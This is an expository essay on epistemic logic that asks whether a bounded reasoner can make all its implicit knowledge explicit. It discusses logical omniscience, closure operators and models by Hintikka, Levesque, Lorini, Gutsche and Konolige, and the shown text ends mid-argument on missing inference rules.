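# Explicit and implicit knowledge: can a bounded reasoner draw out everything it implicitly knows?

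## What is the difference between explicit and implicit knowledge?

A reasoner's explicit knowledge is what it has worked out and holds, while its implicit knowledge is everything that follows from its information, whether or not it has noticed. In this sense, someone who knows the rules of chess implicitly knows whether White can force a win, because the rules determine the answer, although nobody has found it yet. The distinction comes from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, and from epistemic logic, which studies knowledge and belief with formal tools. It raises the question of how much of its implicit knowledge a reasoner with finite means can make explicit just by thinking, and the theory of computation also bears on this question.

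In *Logic and Reasoning*, the logician Johan van Benthem (2007) recalls putting a case to children aged about eight. You are in a restaurant with your parents, and you have ordered fish, your father meat and your mother the vegetarian dish. A new waiter brings the three plates and does not know who gets what. The children said that he would ask who has the fish, and then who has the meat. A girl then called out that he would not ask any more. As van Benthem puts it, "two questions plus one inference are all that is needed".

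Fernando Velázquez-Quesada (2008), in *Inference and Update*, turns the story into a formal model. Three dishes can go to three people in six ways, and at first the waiter cannot tell which is right. The answer to his first question leaves two arrangements. Your mother has the vegetarian dish in one and your father has it in the other, so the waiter does not yet know, even implicitly, where it goes. The second answer leaves one arrangement, so he now knows implicitly that the vegetarian dish is your mother's. To know it explicitly, he still has to infer "your mother has the vegetarian dish" from "you have the fish" and "your father has the meat". This inference rules out no arrangement, since only one was left, but it adds a sentence to the list that the waiter actually holds.

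Velázquez-Quesada calls the two processes update and inference. Update brings in information from outside, through observation or what other people tell the reasoner, and this can include information the reasoner did not have even implicitly. Inference draws only on information the reasoner already has. Logicians have mostly studied the two separately. Van Benthem remarks that a classical logician would have nothing to say about the waiter's questions, which merely supply premises. Logics that specialise in observation leave out inference because of the model of knowledge on which they rest.

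### Possible worlds and logical omniscience

That model is the work of the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, in his book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Its central idea, which van Benthem, in *Implicit and Explicit Stances in Logic*, sets out briefly, is that an agent's information is a range of candidates for the real situation. Logicians call the candidates possible worlds. The waiter's six arrangements are an example. If the range is large the agent knows little, and as new information eliminates candidates the agent comes to know more. Write Kφ for "the agent knows that φ". Then:

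Kφ is true at a world s if and only if φ is true at every world in the agent's range at s.

Two consequences follow almost at once. Suppose first that the agent knows φ → ψ ("if φ then ψ") and also knows φ. Pick any world in the range. Both sentences are true there, so ψ is true there too. Since the choice of world made no difference, ψ is true throughout the range, and the agent knows ψ. This is the K axiom:

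K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ)

If φ is a theorem of logic, it is true at every world, including every world in the range, so the agent knows it. This justifies the rule that one may infer Kφ from a proof of φ.

If ψ follows from the known sentences φ₁, …, φₙ, then the conditional φ₁ → (φ₂ → … → (φₙ → ψ)) is a theorem. The agent knows this conditional by the rule, and n uses of the K axiom yield knowledge of ψ. This holds however long the shortest proof is. Such an agent therefore knows every logical truth and every consequence of what it knows, a condition called logical omniscience.

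In the restaurant example, the second answer leaves only one world. Your mother has the vegetarian dish in that world, so the waiter knows this as soon as he hears the answer. Velázquez-Quesada grants that in such an easy case one might deny that any inference took place. But under the same clause, anyone who knows the axioms of a mathematical theory also knows all its theorems, including those that took centuries to prove, and the model doesn't represent the work of proving them.

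Logically equivalent sentences raise a second difficulty. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Ekaterina Kubyshkina and Mattia Petrolo, 2026) adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. King William III of England knew a good deal about whether England could avoid a war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear war. Let p be "England can avoid war with France" and q be "England can avoid nuclear war with France". The sentence "p, and either q or not q" is logically equivalent to p, because "either q or not q" is a tautology. The two sentences are therefore true in exactly the same worlds, so William cannot know one without the other, whichever range of worlds we use to define his knowledge. Yet it would be odd to credit him with a view about nuclear war.

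One could conclude that Hintikka's account is simply wrong. Van Benthem accepts that few people now regard it as a full analysis of knowledge, but he thinks it a perfect fit for something else, the "semantic information" that an agent has at her disposal. Van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada, in *Inference, Promotion, and the Dynamics of Awareness*, draw the consequence: K describes implicit knowledge, and for implicit knowledge the K axiom is correct. Explicit knowledge needs an operator of its own, which they write Ex. For that operator the corresponding principle has a hole in it:

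Ex(φ → ψ) → (Exφ → [ ] Exψ)

An action belongs in the brackets. An agent who explicitly knows φ → ψ and φ will explicitly know ψ once she has performed that action, which the theory should describe. This seems the right repair, because the derivation of omniscience used only facts about which worlds are in the range and nothing about what the agent had done with her information, so its conclusion can hardly concern what she has worked out.

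### Sentences held and information possessed

The computer scientist Hector Levesque distinguished explicit from implicit belief in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984) and gave both a formal semantics. In his definition, an agent explicitly believes a sentence if it actively holds the sentence to be true, and implicitly believes any sentence that follows from what it believes. Let E be the set of sentences that a reasoner explicitly holds, and let Cn(E) be its deductive closure, the set of all logical consequences of E. If E contains p and p → q but not q, then Cn(E) contains q, along with "p and q", "q or r" and many sentences that nobody would bother to derive. If E already contains all its consequences, so that E = Cn(E), then E is a fixed point of Cn.

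Holding a sentence actively takes more than having it in mind. Fernández-Fernández and Velázquez-Quesada, in *Awareness of and awareness that*, separate entertaining a sentence from acknowledging that it is true, and count only the combination as explicit knowledge. Van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada define explicit knowledge more simply, as implicit knowledge of a sentence that the agent also entertains, but they acknowledge a problem with this definition. A person can consider a conclusion that follows from premises she accepts without seeing that it is true, and the definition still counts her as knowing it explicitly. That is surely a mistake, and Levesque's definition avoids it. A sentence can also belong to E when the agent isn't currently thinking about it, since people hold stored beliefs even while they sleep. How easily someone can recall a stored belief when she needs it is a separate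 question, which Stalnaker discusses as accessibility.

Levesque defines implicit knowledge as whatever follows from the sentences in E. In Hintikka's model, it is whatever is true throughout the range, including information that the reasoner has never put into a sentence. The two approaches agree in many examples, but van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada give a small model in which they differ. The agent's range contains a single world, in which p and q are both true, and p is the only sentence she entertains. She knows p explicitly. In Hintikka's model, she also knows q implicitly, because q is true throughout her range. Under Levesque's definition, she does not know q even implicitly, because q does not follow from p.

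A similar everyday case is when someone is asked how many windows there are in the house where she grew up. She may never have held any sentence about this, but she pictures the rooms, counts the windows, and answers correctly without looking at anything new. The information she already had supported the answer, though no set of sentences she held implied it.

As long as the sentences in E are true throughout the reasoner's range, the information state supports everything in Cn(E) and possibly more. The reasoner implicitly knows each sentence in E, so by the K axiom it also implicitly knows all their consequences. Whatever stops a reasoner from reaching all of Cn(E) therefore also stops it from reaching everything that its information supports. The reverse does not hold, because a reasoner could derive every consequence of its sentences and still miss information that it never put into words.

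Velázquez-Quesada gives two reasons why an agent's deductions may fall short of her implicit information. She may lack a rule that yields the sentence, or she may have the rule but lack some of its premises. A reasoner can lack a rule whether implicit knowledge is defined from explicit knowledge or from the information state. But if a conclusion belongs to Cn(E), then E contains sufficient premises for it by definition, though the reasoner may need many intermediate steps to use them. Implicit knowledge can therefore lie beyond every valid deduction from what the reasoner holds only when it is defined from the information state.

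In the restaurant example, where the information is written down can determine whether a conclusion follows from the waiter's sentences. To infer from the two answers that your mother has the vegetarian dish, the waiter also needs the background fact that each person gets one dish and each dish goes to one person. Velázquez-Quesada supplies this fact as rules the waiter can apply, such as the rule from "you have the fish" to "you do not have the vegetarian dish". It could also be listed among the waiter's sentences. If it were reflected only in the choice of six arrangements as the candidates, the conclusion would still be implicit in the waiter's information state but would not follow from the sentences he holds.

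In some logics, an agent can make any part of her information explicit, whatever sentences she started from. Velázquez-Quesada describes one that van Benthem built around an "act of realization", which can add anything the agent knows implicitly to her explicit sentences. The act requires no premises and no rule, so it is a convenient way to record that a piece of information has become explicit. But it is poor evidence that a finite reasoner could have derived that information, because the act has the same form whether the sentence is trivial or a deep theorem.

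### Tacit knowledge

Psychologists use "implicit" in a different sense, for knowledge that a person cannot put into words. The philosopher Martin Davies sets out this sense in his writing on tacit knowledge, which is another name for it. In the standard example, native speakers produce and recognise well-formed sentences by grammatical rules that most of them could not state. In the laboratory, Arthur Reber showed people strings of letters that an artificial grammar had generated. They became able to sort new strings into those that followed the grammar and those that did not, without being able to report a rule.

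An unnoticed consequence differs from tacit knowledge in two ways. It is usually easy to put into words, as the waiter's conclusion is. More importantly, tacit knowledge already guides what people do, while a theorem that nobody has derived from the axioms does not. A person can often reach an unnoticed consequence by thinking harder about what she believes, but a lifetime of reflecting on her own speech may not reveal the rules of its grammar. The two notions are closest when one starts from the whole information state, since that may include things the reasoner has never put into words. Even so, the woman who counted the windows was able to say how many there were once she tried.

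### Bounded reasoners and reasoning alone

A bounded reasoner, such as any human being, has finite memory, time and inference rules. Velázquez-Quesada's waiter is a fair example of how such a reasoner proceeds. In that system, a rule is a finite set of premises together with a conclusion. The waiter can apply a rule only if he has it and already holds every premise, and each application adds one sentence to what he holds. He can also build new rules from old ones. On his way to the table, before he hears any answer, he can combine three simple rules about who cannot have what into the rule that if you have the fish and your father has the meat, your mother has the vegetarian dish. He still doesn't know who gets which plate, but the new rule saves him steps later.

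Each of these rules covers a single inference about particular people and dishes. A textbook rule such as modus ponens (from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ) is a pattern that covers infinitely many inferences. A finite set of rules therefore need not limit how many conclusions a reasoner could draw, though finite time and memory do.

Reasoning alone is inference from what the reasoner already holds, with no new observation or testimony. It includes building a new rule from rules one already has, but not hearing a new rule from a teacher, which Velázquez-Quesada treats as an update, like hearing a new fact. In that system, neither applying rules nor building them changes the range of worlds, which only observation can narrow. Reasoning adds sentences to E and leaves implicit knowledge unchanged. The result is this simple partly because Velázquez-Quesada restricts the explicit sentences to plain facts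 about the world, excluding sentences about what the reasoner knows.

Levesque wrote of belief, and Hintikka of both belief and knowledge. "Belief" is the right word whenever the sentences in E might be false. Velázquez-Quesada begins with models that place no restriction on the agent's explicit information, so it may be false or even inconsistent, and the agent's rules may lead from truths to falsehoods. He speaks of knowledge only when the real world is always among the candidates, every sentence the agent holds is true, and every rule preserves truth.

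If a reasoner knows everything in E, then everything in Cn(E) is true, and drawing it out can at worst waste effort. The reasoner may still not come to know each consequence, because knowledge requires more than truth and a long chain of steps gives many chances for error. If the reasoner only believes what is in E, the conclusions may be false. One false premise can have any number of false consequences, and in classical logic a contradictory set of beliefs implies every sentence, so a reasoner who drew out all its consequences would believe everything.

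## When do explicit and implicit knowledge coincide?

Under Levesque's definition of implicit knowledge, a reasoner's explicit and implicit knowledge coincide when E = Cn(E), meaning that the reasoner explicitly knows every logical consequence of its explicit knowledge. How hard this condition is to meet depends on the properties of Cn, which the logician Alfred Tarski studied in the 1920s and 1930s.

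Tarski had mathematical theories in mind, where people prove theorems from axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algebraic Propositional Logic* (2016) gives the definition in its modern form. A deduction from a set of sentences X is a finite sequence, and each sentence in it is a member of X, an axiom of logic, or the result of applying a rule to earlier sentences. Cn(X) contains every sentence that has a deduction from X. It is a closure function, which means that it has three properties:

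- Extensivity: X ⊆ Cn(X). Every sentence follows from itself.
- Monotonicity: if X ⊆ Y, then Cn(X) ⊆ Cn(Y). Extra premises never cancel a consequence.
- Idempotence: Cn(Cn(X)) = Cn(X). Whatever follows from the consequences of X already follows from X, since one can join the deductions end to end.

Cn(E) contains everything in E by extensivity, so E = Cn(E) exactly when E contains all of its own consequences.

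This is close to true by definition. The proof uses only extensivity, and it doesn't show how a reasoner might reach a fixed point or whether any reasoner has. But the result does imply that missing a single consequence, however trivial, keeps explicit and implicit knowledge from coinciding, even if the reasoner has worked out all the important ones. Learning more facts doesn't reduce the number of consequences to hold, because by monotonicity a larger set of premises has at least as many. And since the truths of logic follow from any premises, a reasoner at a fixed point must hold all of them, which makes it logically omniscient.

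Some theories assume a reasoner who already believes everything that follows from her beliefs. The standard theory of how beliefs should change, for example, defines a "belief set" as a set with A = Cn(A). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls this an unrealistic idealisation that is useful because it simplifies the logic. It also reports the philosopher Isaac Levi's interpretation, in which a belief set contains the sentences that a person is committed to believing, which are more than she actually believes. On that reading, a belief set is a set of implicit beliefs, and we can't infer anything about her explicit beliefs from the fact that it is closed.

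An axiom can also make explicit and implicit knowledge coincide. Giordani, in *On the Factivity of Implicit Intersubjective Knowledge*, counts a sentence as implicitly known if the agent would know it explicitly after some course of inference. He then considers adding the axiom that whatever is implicitly known is already explicitly known. This removes the distinction and restores a standard logic of knowledge, but it ascribes "infinite inferential power" to the agent, who is then no longer a bounded reasoner.

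### Deduction does not move the target

A reasoner who is not at a fixed point can try to reach one by deducing. Let E₀ be what it holds at the start and Eₙ what it holds after n deductions. Its implicit knowledge does not grow as it works, because whatever follows from its new conclusions already followed from E₀. Formally, if E₀ ⊆ Eₙ ⊆ Cn(E₀), then Cn(Eₙ) = Cn(E₀).

The proof takes two steps:

1. Since E₀ ⊆ Eₙ, monotonicity gives Cn(E₀) ⊆ Cn(Eₙ).
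2. Since Eₙ ⊆ Cn(E₀), monotonicity gives Cn(Eₙ) ⊆ Cn(Cn(E₀)), and by idempotence the set on the right is just Cn(E₀).

Each set contains the other, so they are equal.

A reasoner that forgets nothing and adds only what follows from what it holds always satisfies the condition. It satisfies it at the start, by extensivity. Suppose it still does after n deductions. The next sentence it adds belongs to Cn(Eₙ), which we have just shown equals Cn(E₀), so Eₙ₊₁ also lies inside Cn(E₀).

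If a reasoner holds p, p → q and q → r, it can deduce q. The sentence r already followed from its premises, but deducing q leaves r one application of modus ponens away instead of two. This must be what mathematicians mean, at least as far as logic goes, when they say that a theorem has opened up a field. The theorem puts other results within reach that had followed from the axioms all along. Each deduction of a new sentence leaves the reasoner with one fewer consequence to deduce and adds no new ones.

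In *An Epistemic Theory of Deductive Arguments*, the logician Emiliano Lorini (2025) compares an agent who holds p and p → q with one who holds p, p → q and q. Both can deduce q, so both implicitly believe it. But if each attends only to q and sets its other beliefs aside, the second agent still has q, while the first has nothing to deduce it from. Deducing a consequence therefore also makes it a separate belief, which could survive the loss of the premises.

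Both halves of the condition are necessary. If the reasoner forgets p and p → q after deducing q, it no longer holds all of E₀, and Cn({q}) is smaller than Cn(E₀). If it mistakenly adds a sentence that doesn't follow, Eₙ is no longer inside Cn(E₀) and the set of consequences grows, as it does when the reasoner observes something new. Sentences about the reasoner's own knowledge also cause trouble, since it must drop "I have not yet concluded that q" once it concludes that q.

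### No finite set is closed

So the target stays where it is. It is also infinite, at least in classical logic. Consider what follows from no premises at all:

p → p, p → (p → p), p → (p → (p → p)), …

Each of these is a tautology, and each is longer than the one before, so Cn(∅) is infinite. By monotonicity, Cn(∅) is a subset of Cn(E) for every E, so a finite set never contains all its consequences. Even a reasoner with no information about the world has infinitely many logical truths left to deduce.

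A bounded reasoner has finite memory, so it can store only finitely many sentences at any moment. Its implicit knowledge contains infinitely many, so its explicit knowledge always falls short. Even after a million deductions, infinitely many consequences are still missing. The reasoner might still reach any given consequence eventually, but it can never hold them all at once.

In theories of belief change, the sets that such a reasoner can have are called "belief bases". Bayerkuhnlein, Özcep and Wolter (2026), in *But Not Because You Said So!*, describe them as finite and not deductively closed, and note that this allows a distinction between explicit and implicit beliefs. Under classical logic, a finite set cannot be deductively closed.

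This argument may seem unsatisfying, because someone who has grasped p → p seems to miss nothing of substance by never writing down p → (p → (p → p)). Perhaps we should count only what sentences express, not the many ways of expressing it.

### Counting propositions instead of sentences

A proposition here is the set of possible worlds where a given sentence is true. Logically equivalent sentences therefore express the same proposition, and every tautology expresses the set of all worlds. If the language has finitely many atomic sentences (sentences such as p, with no logical structure), it can distinguish only finitely many worlds, so there are only finitely many propositions.

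Three atomic sentences, each either true or false, give 2³ = 8 worlds. A proposition is a set of worlds, so there are 2⁸ = 256 propositions. Suppose the reasoner's information leaves two worlds open. It supports a proposition if that proposition contains both of them. Each of the six excluded worlds can be in the proposition or out of it, so the information supports 2⁶ = 64 propositions. In general, the number supported is 2 raised to the number of excluded worlds.

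The waiter had six arrangements to choose from, so there are 2⁶ = 64 propositions. The table compares the waiter's case with the case of three atoms and a case of ten atoms in which half the worlds are open.

| Case | Worlds | Worlds left open | Propositions supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiter, before any answer | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Waiter, after the first answer | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| Waiter, after the second answer | 6 | 1 | 32 |
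| Three atoms | 8 | 2 | 64 |
| Ten atoms | 1,024 | 512 | 2⁵¹² |

A patient waiter could go through 32 propositions, but no bounded reasoner could go through 2⁵¹², which is about 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴. More information increases the number of propositions to go through. If the reasoner with ten atoms learned enough to exclude half of its remaining worlds, the number of propositions its information supports would rise from 2⁵¹² to 2⁷⁶⁸.

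Ten atoms is not many, since the restaurant story alone needs nine, one for each pairing of a person with a dish. Nine atoms allow 512 combinations of true and false. The waiter's problem looked small because the model included only the six combinations in which each person gets a different dish. If we instead count all 512 combinations as worlds and treat that restriction as part of his information, then after the second answer his information supports 2⁵¹¹ propositions, although he knows no more about the plates than he did under the smaller model.

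The reasoner does not need to hold these propositions one by one. If the two worlds left open in the case of three atoms are those in which p and q are true, the single sentence "p and q" sums up all the information, and the other 63 propositions follow from it. This is why a small memory can carry a lot of information. But if we say that a reasoner who holds "p and q" also holds the other 63 explicitly because they follow from it, explicit and implicit knowledge coincide simply because we have defined them that way.

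Counting propositions also credits the reasoner with too much. Since all tautologies express the same proposition, anyone who accepts "p or not p" would count as having worked out every truth of propositional logic, including some that take many pages to check. Yet we use deduction to find out that a long sentence expresses the same proposition as a short one. Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, makes a related complaint about a logic by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, in which an agent who explicitly believes a sentence also explicitly believes all its logical equivalents. In his view, this leaves part of the problem of logical omniscience unsolved. I think the complaint applies here too, because counting propositions makes what the reasoner must draw out finite by ignoring some of the deduction that the notion of explicit knowledge was meant to record.

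It also depends on the vocabulary being finite. With infinitely many atoms, p₁ has the consequences "p₁ or p₂", "p₁ or p₃", "p₁ or p₄" and so on. These all express different propositions, so there are again infinitely many to derive.

### When a reasoner can finish

A more modest way to make the target finite is to ask only for atomic facts. From p, p → q and q → r, one application of modus ponens yields q and a second yields r. The reasoner then holds every atomic sentence that follows from its premises, and modus ponens yields nothing new. With conditionals this simple, the process always ends quickly, because each useful step adds a new atomic sentence, and n atoms allow at most n such steps.

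The resulting set, {p, p → q, q → r, q, r}, is closed under modus ponens but not under classical consequence, since it lacks p → r, "p and q" and infinitely many other consequences. With other premises, even an atomic fact that follows may not be derivable by modus ponens. If the reasoner holds "p or q", p → r and q → r, then r follows, because it is true whichever of p and q is true. But the reasoner cannot apply modus ponens, since it holds neither p nor q. It needs a rule for reasoning by cases to derive r.

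Whether a set is closed thus depends on the logic. Levesque used this dependence to separate explicit from implicit belief. *Explicit and Implicit Belief in First Degree Entailment with Strict Implication* follows him in treating explicit beliefs as closed under a weak logic and implicit beliefs as, roughly, their classical closure. Under a weaker logic, the set of sentences to be derived can still be infinite. First-degree entailment, the logic the paper starts from, allows one to infer "p or q" from p for every sentence q.

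### When closure is not enough

If we define implicit knowledge by the information state, as Hintikka's model does, a reasoner that holds every classical consequence of its sentences may still know some things only implicitly.

Let W be the set of worlds that the reasoner's information leaves open. In Hintikka's model, the reasoner implicitly knows Th(W), the set of sentences true at all of these worlds. Explicit and implicit knowledge coincide when E, the set of sentences the reasoner explicitly knows, equals Th(W). This requires E to be closed under logical consequence, because Th(W) always includes its own consequences.

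Closure under deduction is not sufficient for explicit and implicit knowledge to coincide. The agent in van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada's small model explicitly knows only p, although q is also true in every world she considers possible. If she deduces everything that follows from p, her explicit knowledge becomes E = Cn({p}), a fixed point to which further deduction adds nothing. E does not contain q, because p could be true while q is false. She therefore still knows q only implicitly.

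How could a reasoner's information go beyond its sentences? Lorini builds a logic in which we can see one source of the difference. He objects to standard models that they take the worlds an agent considers possible as given, without explaining where they come from. In his logic they come from belief bases. The construction goes as follows:

- Each agent has a belief base, which is a set of sentences. The agent explicitly believes a sentence if it is in the base.
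- A state consists of a belief base for every agent together with the atomic facts that are true. A state is an alternative for an agent if every sentence in the agent's base is true there.
- A context is a set of states, those compatible with the agents' common ground, meaning what they all take for granted.
- An agent implicitly believes a sentence if it is true at every one of the agent's alternatives within the context.

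In Lorini's example, the first agent's base contains p and the sentence "the second agent explicitly believes p", while the second agent's base contains only p. Their common ground is that p implies q. Both therefore implicitly believe "p and q", and the first implicitly believes that the second does. But neither base contains q or p → q. Even if the second agent drew out every consequence of its base, it would not arrive at q, because the conditional it needs is in the common ground and not in its base.

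Lorini mentions the common knowledge that nobody can be in Paris and Rome at once. Someone whose base contains "Ann is in Paris" then implicitly believes that Ann is not in Rome, even if the base contains no sentence about Rome. If the context contains every state, the common ground is empty, and the agent's implicit beliefs about plain facts are just what follows from its base. The same would be true if the common ground were added to the base, but the agent could not infer the common ground from its base alone.

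Implicit knowledge may also have sources other than explicit beliefs and common ground. Lorini also describes models in which an agent's explicit beliefs must be true in all of its alternatives, but not every world where those beliefs are true has to be an alternative. An agent in such a model can rule out a world that is compatible with both its explicit beliefs and the common ground. The woman who could count the windows of her childhood home may be an example, since her memory of the rooms ruled out every wrong number before she had a sentence about any of those numbers.

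Lorini proves that, for finite models, this looser requirement makes no difference to which sentences of his language can be true. For each agent and each world, he takes an atomic sentence that occurs nowhere else, makes it true at exactly the worlds the agent considers possible, and adds it to the agent's base. The base then excludes everything that the agent's information excludes, and the rest of the model is unchanged. There are always enough unused atomic sentences because the language has infinitely many. Adding one sentence can therefore make a reasoner's base match its information, but the reasoner could not have deduced that sentence, since it does not follow from the original base.

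In Fagin and Halpern's logic, an agent explicitly knows whatever it implicitly knows and is aware of, so explicit and implicit knowledge also coincide if the agent is aware of every sentence. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) presents a logic in which awareness of every sentence is not enough.

### A closure function for each agent

In Lorini's logic, an agent implicitly believes everything that follows in the context from the sentences it holds, however few they are. Linda Gutsche (2026), in *A Closure-Based Semantics for Inconsistency Tolerant Agents*, generalises this logic to agents who are worse at deduction. She keeps the belief bases but replaces the alternatives with a closure function Cnₐ for each agent a, where Cnₐ(X) is everything that a can infer from X. Agent a implicitly believes φ if φ is in Cnₐ(Bₐ), where Bₐ is a's belief base.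 The function must be extensive, monotonic and idempotent but is otherwise unrestricted, so it may leave out sentences that do follow and include sentences that don't.

In Gutsche's example, Alice has four beliefs about a restaurant. She finds it cheap. She thinks no restaurant is both cheap and expensive by her own standards. She thinks Bob finds cheap whatever she finds cheap. And she has learned from experience that she finds expensive whatever Bob calls cheap. These beliefs are inconsistent, so in classical logic they imply every sentence. But suppose Alice only combines beliefs that bear on the same question. When she asks how the restaurant rates by her own standards, she infers that it isn't expensive. When she asks how Bob would rate it, she infers that he finds it cheap. She never combines the two lines of thought, and she draws no other conclusions.

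Once Alice has drawn her two inferences, her explicit beliefs are a fixed point of her closure function. She can infer nothing more, although a great deal still follows from what she believes. Her explicit and implicit beliefs therefore coincide if "implicit" means whatever she is able to infer, but they still differ greatly if it means everything that follows from her beliefs. An argument that a reasoner has drawn out all its implicit knowledge must use the same meaning throughout.

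Gutsche also reports that any situation in which all agents are deductively complete has a Hintikka-style model, usually called a Kripke model, and that no other agents have one that represents them faithfully. A deductively complete agent's closure function includes all propositional tautologies, modus ponens, the K axiom, the rule that what is provable is implicitly believed, and the principle that explicit beliefs are also implicit ones. Gutsche states this result without proof in a short workshop paper. It has a precedent from 1984, when the computer scientist Kurt Konolige gave each agent its own sound but possibly incomplete rules and proved that the theory reduces to the standard one when the rules are complete.

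A standard Kripke model cannot show whether a reasoner has reached a fixed point, where its beliefs already include all their logical consequences. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) takes belief sets from Kripke models and notes that each satisfies Cn(K) = K. Such models guarantee this equality regardless of what the agent has worked out.

The proof that deduction leaves the target fixed used only monotonicity and idempotence, so it holds for every agent in Gutsche's semantics, with Cnₐ in place of Cn. It fails for an agent defined by what it can infer in a limited number of steps. Giordani discusses operators of this kind, which apply all of an agent's rules a fixed number of times. If the only rule is modus ponens and it is applied once, the operator adds q to p, p → q and q → r. It adds r only when it is applied again to the result.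 So the operator isn't idempotent, and the target changes, because the agent can reach r only after deducing q. Gutsche notes that one could replace closure functions with arbitrary functions, which would allow agents like this. In her semantics as it stands, an agent may lack a rule or fail to apply it where it would help, but there is no limit on the number of steps it can take.

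## What keeps implicit knowledge from being explicit, and which obstacles can reasoning remove?

A reasoner may fail to make all its implicit knowledge explicit because it has not finished deducing, or because the remaining deductions would take more time or memory than it has. In both cases it could at least take the next step. Sometimes it can't, because its picture of the world may contain gaps or contradictions, or it may lack a rule or concept that the conclusion requires. It may also have all the premises but never use them together.

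Fagin and Halpern's *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985) presents three logics for reasoners who are not logically omniscient. One extends Levesque's logic of explicit and implicit belief. Another requires an agent to be aware of a concept before she can have beliefs about it, and the third treats an agent as a society of minds, each with its own cluster of beliefs. Konolige's logic, from about the same time, instead attributes the lack of omniscience to the agent's incomplete inference rules. In each model, explicit and implicit knowledge coincide under some condition, but a reasoner cannot always meet that condition just by thinking.

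### Gaps and contradictions

Levesque replaced possible worlds with what he called situations. A possible world makes every atomic sentence either true or false, and never both. A situation may support the truth of p, its falsity, neither or both. It is partial if it is silent about some sentence, and incoherent if it supports both the truth and the falsity of one. Because supporting the truth of a sentence and supporting its falsity are now separate matters, each connective needs a clause for both:

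- A situation supports the truth of "not φ" if it supports the falsity of φ, and the falsity of "not φ" if it supports the truth of φ.
- It supports the truth of "φ or ψ" if it supports the truth of at least one of them, and the falsity of "φ or ψ" if it supports the falsity of both.
- The conditional φ → ψ is short for "not φ, or ψ".

In Levesque's model, an agent considers a set of situations and explicitly believes φ if all of them support the truth of φ. Levesque then removes the incoherent situations and fills in each partial one in every possible way, which leaves a set of possible worlds. The agent implicitly believes whatever is true at all of these worlds.

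Such an agent can believe p and p → q without believing q. Suppose she considers two situations, s and t. Situation s supports the truth of both p and q. Situation t supports both the truth and the falsity of p, but neither the truth nor the falsity of q.

1. Both situations support the truth of p, so she explicitly believes p.
2. Situation s supports "not p, or q" because it supports q. Situation t supports it too, because it supports the falsity of p. So she explicitly believes p → q.
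3. Situation t does not support q, so she does not explicitly believe q.
4. No possible world agrees with t, since no world makes p both true and false. Every world that agrees with s makes q true, so she implicitly believes q.

The incoherent situation is essential here because a coherent situation that supports p cannot also support "not p". It can therefore support p → q only by supporting q. Situations can also be partial. If a situation supports neither q nor "not q", it does not support "q or not q", so an agent who considers it does not believe this tautology. The account therefore correctly allows William III to believe that England can avoid war with France without believing anything about nuclear war.

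Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) make both points precise for a similar logic of their own in *Reasoning About Knowledge*. An agent who knows "p or not p" for every atomic sentence p in a tautology also knows the tautology. An agent who knows φ and φ → ψ also knows ψ if she knows that the situation is coherent with respect to φ. Otherwise, it follows only that she knows "ψ, or both φ and not φ".

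Levesque's logic is closely connected to relevance logic. Relevance logicians such as Alan Ross Anderson and Nuel Belnap deny that a contradiction implies every sentence and that every sentence implies every tautology, because the premise may have nothing to do with the conclusion. For sentences that do not mention belief, Levesque proved that explicitly believing φ guarantees explicitly believing ψ exactly when φ entails ψ in their first-degree entailment.

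This weaker logic can be much easier to compute with. Suppose the agent's beliefs and the sentence we ask about are both in conjunctive normal form, meaning that each is a conjunction of clauses, and each clause is a disjunction of atomic sentences and negated atomic sentences. Then she believes the sentence exactly when each of its clauses includes every part of some clause she believes. If her clauses are "p" and "not p, or q", she believes "p or r", because it includes "p". She does not believe "q", because it includes neither "p" nor the whole of "not p, or q". A computer can make these comparisons in time at worst proportional to the length of her beliefs multiplied by the length of the sentence, whereas no known method tests classical consequence quickly in every case. In the closely related logic of Fagin and colleagues, any sentence that passes the quick test also follows classically,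 but a sentence that fails it may still follow classically.

An agent of this kind still reasons perfectly, but in a weaker logic. She believes everything that follows from her beliefs by first-degree entailment, however long the sentence. When the sentences are not in conjunctive normal form, working out what she believes can be as hard as testing classical consequence. Fagin and colleagues accept that beliefs are still closed under consequence in their own version, and suggest that this may be more reasonable when the logic is weaker. That may be good enough for a database, whose designers can choose a logic for its speed. It seems wrong as an account of people, since someone who fails to conclude q from p and p → q is usually tired or distracted, not considering a situation in which p is both true and false.

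In Levesque's model, explicit and implicit belief coincide if every situation the agent considers is a possible world. She can meet this condition without observation. She can exclude incoherent situations by logic alone, and she can replace a situation that leaves open whether q is true with two, one in which q is true and one in which it is false. She would need a great many replacements if there were many atomic sentences, but the task is finite for any particular sentence.

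The agent cannot always rule out a situation by believing more sentences, though. If she comes to believe "q or not q", she no longer considers any situation that supports neither the truth nor the falsity of q. But believing "not both p and not p" does not rule out situation t, because t supports both the truth and the falsity of "p and not p", and so also supports the truth of "not both p and not p". For this reason Fagin and colleagues need a stronger kind of conditional even to state that a situation is coherent. The agent can believe the law of non-contradiction and still consider situations that violate it, and she has to apply the law to rule them out.

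### Missing rules

In Konolige's deduction model, a reasoner has a base set of sentences and a set of inference rules, and it believes every sentence it can derive from the base with those rules. The rules must be sound, and the reasoner must be able to compute each application, but the rules need not yield every classical consequence. For a set of sentences E, R(E) is the set of sentences derivable from E in any number of steps, including steps the reasoner has not yet taken. A classical consequence of E is therefore missing from R(E) only if the reasoner lacks a rule needed to derive it.

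Explicit and implicit belief, in Konolige's sense, coincide if the reasoner's rules are complete, so that R(E) = Cn(E) for every E. A reasoner that believes "p or q", p → r and q → r but has only modus ponens can't derive r, because it can't reason by cases. Its R(E) is therefore just E, and r remains implicit.

One might try to make up for the missing rule with another premise. Suppose someone tells the reasoner:

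(p or q) → ((p → r) → ((q → r) → r))

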